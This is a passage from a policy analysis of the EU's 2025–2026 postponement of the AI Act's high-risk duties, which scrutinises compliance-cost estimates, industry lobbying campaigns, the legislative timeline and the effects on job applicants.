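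The statement attributes the €319,000 to the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, but that attribution is doubtful. Much smaller amounts appear in a cost table published with *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion from the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal quality-control body. The table lists €6,000–7,000 initially and €5,000–8,000 in recurring costs for each AI application, plus €3,000–7,500 to verify compliance.

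The larger sum more likely comes from a study the Commission ordered from outside researchers. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) state in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* that it reflects only their own views. CEPS (2021), the think tank that led the work, explained that an entirely new quality management system (the procedures a company uses to design, test and monitor its products) could cost €193,000–330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The €319,000 falls within the set-up range, and DIGITALEUROPE (2023) had earlier attributed a cost of around €300,000 for a company of 50 people to "the supporting study".

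CEPS stressed that only a company with no quality management system would pay the full amount, and that later products would cost less. If the €319,000 is mainly the price of such a system, a company would pay most of it only once, however many AI systems it sold.

The Commission's smaller figures also have weaknesses. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left out quality management systems on the grounds that most companies making AI already had them. That is plausible for a maker of medical devices but less so for a startup selling recruitment software. Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, objected that the assessment used an hourly wage of €32, well below what AI developers and compliance specialists earn.

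The March statement cites the German study for the €600,000, but Kilian and colleagues themselves estimate €100,000–300,000 a year. They report about €100,000 for compliance staff, and one medical technology company expected certification to cost more than €200,000. The signatories probably reached their total by adding these two amounts to €319,000, which gives €619,000.

The sum includes a year of staff costs as an initial expense, although the statement adds annual costs separately. It may also count some work twice, because Renda and colleagues based their estimates on the time staff would spend on compliance. It also includes outside certification, which most Annex III systems do not need. A medical technology startup with no existing procedures might face a bill of this size, but the total is a poor guide for small companies in general.

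The profit figure is also inconsistent with the €600,000. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, estimated costs of up to €400,000 for a small business with a turnover of €10 million. With a profit margin of 10%, that business would earn €1 million a year, and €400,000 would be 40% of its profit. The €319,000 would be 32% and the €600,000 would be 60%.

| Figure | Probable origin | What it covers | Type of company | Per company or per system |
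|---|---|---|---|---|
| €6,000–7,000 | Table with the Regulatory Scrutiny Board opinion | Initial cost of meeting the requirements | Any | Per system |
| €319,000 | Support study by Renda and colleagues | Probably a new quality management system | About 50 staff, no existing system | Mostly per company |
| €150,000 a year | "Commission's own analysis", with no further source | Continuing costs | Small or medium-sized | Unclear |
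| €600,000 | €319,000 plus amounts from Kilian and colleagues | Set-up, a year of staff costs, certification | No single type | Mixed |
| €100,000–300,000 a year | Kilian and colleagues | Compliance costs reported in interviews | 5 to 4,000 staff | Mostly per company |

The German study also has a sponsor with a stake in the debate, General Catalyst, which leads the EU AI Champions Initiative. Kilian runs CertifAI, which tests AI systems. The interviews still have some value, but 23 companies cannot give a reliable average for Europe.

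In its November 2025 proposal, the European Commission warned that missing standards and late appointments of national authorities could significantly raise compliance costs. But it did not carry out an impact assessment that might have replaced the 2021 estimates. A delay would save companies money if it spared them from paying for expert opinions before a standard arrived, but it would only postpone the cost of a quality management system.

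### What a delay means for a job applicant

Under the original timetable, providers of AI tools that sort job applications would have had to check their training data for bias, test the tools' accuracy, keep records and make sure a person could oversee the tools from August 2026. Moving the start date to December 2027 leaves applicants without these safeguards for another 16 months.

Applicants still have rights under equality and data protection law, but to use them they generally have to suspect that software treated them unfairly and then complain. The AI Act requires the provider to act before anyone has been turned down. Renda and colleagues described bias and discrimination as perhaps the most widely documented risks of AI to fundamental rights, and noted that serious effects can occur unintentionally. The July signatories also pointed out that the Commission had withdrawn the AI Liability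 Directive, a proposal meant to better protect people harmed by AI.

The high-risk duties would not guarantee fair treatment. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could follow every step in a standard and still sell a harmful system. With a delay, applicants would lose checks whose value depends partly on the unfinished standards.

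Some of the loss could last well beyond 2027. The Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. If that cut-off moves with the start date, a company could release a recruitment tool in November 2027 and keep selling it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the original timetable, the same tool would have had to meet them from its first sale.

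## How the Commission moved from refusing a pause to proposing a delay

Governments were asking for a delay before most of the industry letters appeared. When EU ministers discussed Poland's stop-the-clock proposal in early June 2025, the Czech deputy industry minister, Jan Kavalirek, wanted a two-year delay for every part of the AI Act not yet in force. Four weeks later, the company heads of the EU AI Champions Initiative also asked for a two-year delay. Spain's digital minister, Oscar López, supported simpler rules but not deregulation: "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks."

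At the same meeting, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that if standards and guidelines were late, the EU "should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act". She also warned that talk of a delay had already made companies less willing to engage with the process. Andrews reports in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* that Kai Zenner, who runs the office of German MEP Axel Voss, described the Commission as "heavily divided" on the question.

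### The refusal of 4 July

On 4 July, the day after the company heads published their letter, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that "there is no stop the clock, there is no grace period", referring to deadlines already in law. IAPP reports that another spokesperson said "all options" remained open for the simplification package due later in the year. So the Commission refused to pause the Act that summer but did not promise to keep the later dates.

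The GPAI duties started to apply on 2 August 2025, as planned. After that, the argument over delay was mostly about the high-risk duties.

### The proposal of 19 November

The Commission consulted widely before it proposed the delay. In the spring and summer, three consultations on AI adoption, cybersecurity and data drew a total of 718 responses. A call for evidence on the simplification package drew another 513, and 106 small and medium-sized companies answered a separate questionnaire. The call for evidence closed on 14 October, 36 days before the Commission published its proposal, so officials had probably settled the main ideas by then.

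The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) would have delayed the high-risk duties until after the Commission decided that enough support for compliance was available, in the form of harmonised standards, common specifications or its own guidelines. The duties would have applied six months after that decision for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, and twelve months after it for AI in products under Annex I. If the Commission made no decision, or made it late, the duties would have started anyway on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

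A decision on 1 December 2026, for instance, would have started the Annex III duties on 1 June 2027 and the Annex I duties on 1 December 2027. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have affected when the Annex III duties started, because the final date would have come first.

The Commission's proposal was close to DIGITALEUROPE's 12-month rule but less generous. It set final dates, offered only six months for Annex III systems, and would have let the Commission start the countdown on the basis of guidelines, even if no standard was ready.

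The mechanism had a weakness because companies would not have known their deadline until the Commission made its decision, and might then have had only six months to prepare. The European Commission's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a set of slides for member states dated 15 December, begins with the question of why the Commission had not simply moved the dates.

The Commission did not do an impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and that there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. That reasoning is doubtful because new fixed dates were a clear alternative, which Parliament and the Council later chose.

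### Two industry campaigns in 2026

DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the delay in November but soon worried about the rest of the package. In a press release of 16 February, *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026), it complained that lawmakers were avoiding larger changes for fear of missing the August deadline. It wanted the Commission to put the delay in a separate law so that Parliament and the Council could take their time over the reforms. Its position paper of the same day, *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), called the time pressure "artificial".

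The sustainability directive of 2025 was a precedent for passing the delay separately, but DIGITALEUROPE made its request late. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a compilation of comments from 21 member states, shows that governments were already working on a second compromise text, with comments due on 26 February. The split might not have helped DIGITALEUROPE, because once the delay was law, governments content with the rest of the Act would have had little reason to hurry the remaining changes.

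DIGITALEUROPE and ERT signed the joint statement of 12 March, which repeated the request for a separate law. DIGITALEUROPE announced 45 associations as signatories, but the published list has 48. Many of them, including MedTech Europe, the engineering association Orgalim and the carmakers' association ACEA, represent manufacturers. CCIA Europe did not sign. The signatories also asked lawmakers to move the products in Section A of Annex I to Section B, so that each sector's own law would set the AI requirements.

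On 10 April, CCIA Europe and 14 other associations signed a different statement, BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). BSA represents software companies, and the other signatories included the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU and several internet industry groups. DIGITALEUROPE did not sign it. ACEA was the only association to sign both statements.

By April, both Parliament and the Council had adopted negotiating positions with fixed dates for the high-risk duties. The April signatories welcomed this and wanted a quick agreement on the whole package, while the March signatories wanted to take the delay out of the package. Both groups supported the change to Annex I, which was by then Parliament's position.

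Their other requests fit their different memberships. The April signatories wanted more time to comply with the Act's rules on labelling AI-generated content, which matter most to companies that offer chatbots and image generators. The Commission had proposed a six-month grace period for systems already on the market. The signatories asked for twelve months and wanted new systems included. The March statement does not mention labelling.

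### From proposal to law

Negotiators had expected to finish in late April but could not agree on Annex I, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release. The Council approved it on 29 June. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties were due to start.

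The negotiations suggest that larger amendments did endanger the delay, an idea DIGITALEUROPE had rejected in February as a "false dilemma". A dispute over one of these amendments held up the agreement, and the original deadline would have passed if negotiators had taken another week.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms that the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The Commission had proposed these as the latest possible dates, with a mechanism that could have brought them forward. Dropping that mechanism gave companies certainty but removed the chance of earlier protection for people affected by high-risk systems. The duties will start on those dates even if standards are still missing, unless lawmakers amend the Act again.

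The cut-off for the exemption of high-risk systems already on the market moves with the new dates. If one copy is sold before the cut-off, every later copy of the same design is exempt. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Parliament and the Council made some parts of the package stricter than the Commission had proposed. They shortened the grace period for marking AI-generated content from six months to four. They also banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. National authorities, however, got more time to set up regulatory sandboxes, until 2 August 2027 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

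### The new dates and the dates industry wanted

| | Annex III uses | Annex I products |
|---|---|---|
| Original Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Two-year pause (EU AI Champions) | August 2028 | August 2029, if the two years ran from the original date |
| DIGITALEUROPE's rule, with the last standards in December 2026 | December 2027 | No direct duties |
| Commission's proposal | Six months after its decision; 2 December 2027 at the latest | Twelve months after its decision; 2 August 2028 at the latest |
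| Final law | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028; machinery under its own law |

The law delays the Annex III duties by 16 months, two-thirds of what the company heads requested, and the Annex I duties by 12. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) gives 17 months for Annex III, but the official dates are 16 months apart.

For Annex III, the result matches DIGITALEUROPE's rule almost exactly, but only if the last standards arrive in December 2026, as the association forecast. If the last standard came out in March 2027, the rule would delay the matching requirement until March 2028, while the law would give companies about nine months to prepare. For a standard published in mid-2026, the law gives companies more time than DIGITALEUROPE asked for.

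### What industry got besides a delay

The two coalitions that wanted to pause the GPAI rules did not get their pause. The Commission never proposed to postpone those duties, and the law leaves their start date at 2 August 2025. DIGITALEUROPE did not get its exemption for older models either.

The law does change how the EU supervises some companies that develop these models. The AI Office becomes the only supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. A large American provider may prefer one regulator in Brussels to 27 national ones, even though the AI Office can inspect premises and impose fines. DIGITALEUROPE had also wanted a stronger AI Office, but one independent of the Commission.

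DIGITALEUROPE's other requests had mixed results:

| Subject | DIGITALEUROPE, June 2025 | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex I | Treat all products as in Section B | No move | Machinery moves |
| Common specifications | Abolish | Keep | Keep |
| Registering systems judged not to be high-risk | Abolish the whole database | End this duty | Keep it, with fewer details |
| Sensitive data for bias checks | Allow when "necessary" | "Necessary" | "Strictly necessary", but for more companies |
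| GPAI models from before August 2025 | Exempt from most duties | No exemption | No exemption |

Annex I was the most important of these for manufacturers, and the outcome was a compromise in which only machinery moves to Section B. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery law. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. Machine makers will therefore follow one law instead of two, but they may not have less work to do.

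Medical devices, toys, lifts and the other product groups stay in Section A. For these, the Commission must decide by 2 August 2027 where a sector's own law already protects people equally well, and can then limit the matching AI Act duties. A maker of surgical robots will not know which duties remain until the Commission decides. If that happens on the last possible day, the company will have one year left before it must comply.

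The law also narrows the definition of a "safety component", which determines whether much of the AI in regulated products counts as high-risk. Under the new wording, software that only improves a machine's efficiency or convenience does not serve a safety function, but it can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. The practical effect will depend on how authorities interpret that condition.

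Another change addresses the shortage of outside assessors that DIGITALEUROPE had pointed out. Assessors already approved under a product law can check AI systems under certain conditions for 18 months, until late January 2028. After that, they will need full authorisation under the AI Act. The Annex I duties don't start until August 2028, so the measure probably helps mainly manufacturers that seek an assessment early.

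Raposo considers the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU mainly gained time. That seems fair for most Annex III companies, whose duties are largely unchanged but start later, though less so for machinery makers, whose position has changed permanently.

### How much the lobbying mattered

DIGITALEUROPE says it has led industry calls for simplification since early 2025. The German AI Association (KIBV) makes the stronger claim that several of the Commission's amendments "directly respond to positions the KIBV has advocated for", including the link between the start of the high-risk duties and the availability of support (KIBV, 2026). Both associations have an interest in impressing their members, so these claims are weak evidence of influence. The claims also weaken each other somewhat, because at least three groups had asked for such a link: DIGITALEUROPE, KIBV and the B9+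 business confederations. The similarity between the proposal and DIGITALEUROPE's paper does not show whose version the Commission used, or whether it used any of them.

Virkkunen raised the possibility of a postponement in early June, about three weeks before CCIA Europe's public call and four weeks before the company heads' letter, so neither document can have caused her statement. DIGITALEUROPE's paper came out only a day or two before the ministers met, which left little time for it to have much effect. Companies may well have lobbied in private before June, and the GPAI code had been in dispute since the spring. But Poland and the Czech Republic were already asking for a delay, and in reporting CCIA's call on 26 June, Agence Europe listed Germany among the countries where the idea was gaining ground.

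Governments also had more power over the outcome than any association, because a delay needed the Council's approval. The Commission discussed the simplification package with governments in Council working groups in June and September.

The Commission gave late standards, missing guidance and slow appointments of national authorities as its reasons for the delay, and these were real problems. The standards bodies missed their extended deadline of August 2025, after Regnier's refusal and before the November proposal. With no standards and less than a year left, the Commission would have had to address the Annex III deadline even without the industry letters.

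Instead of proposing a delay, the Commission could have written common specifications, or kept the original dates and relied on guidance. Lobbying could have affected that choice. The proposal mentions "a large number of bilateral meetings" with stakeholders in 2025 but does not name the participants, and refers to a staff working document for a fuller account of their views. Minutes of those meetings would be better evidence of that influence than any comparison of texts.

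The Commission's AI proposal did not delay the GPAI duties. Such a delay would have been the most obvious thing for large American technology companies to win, so they were probably not the main force behind the proposal, though they may have influenced other parts of it. BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites a Corporate Europe Observatory article on how Big Tech shaped the EU's rollback of digital rights.

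The case for industry influence is stronger for the permanent changes, because late standards do not explain them. For example, the November proposal adopted the wording DIGITALEUROPE had requested for the rule on using sensitive data to check AI systems for bias. However, other groups may have wanted the same change, and lawmakers restored the original wording. Machinery is a better example. The Commission had not proposed moving any products to Section B, but DIGITALEUROPE had asked for this since June 2025. In March 2026, 48 associations repeated the request, and within a month Parliament's position included it. The final law kept the change for machinery. Governments with large engineering industries may have wanted it too, but it is hard to see why lawmakers would have added it without pressure from manufacturers.
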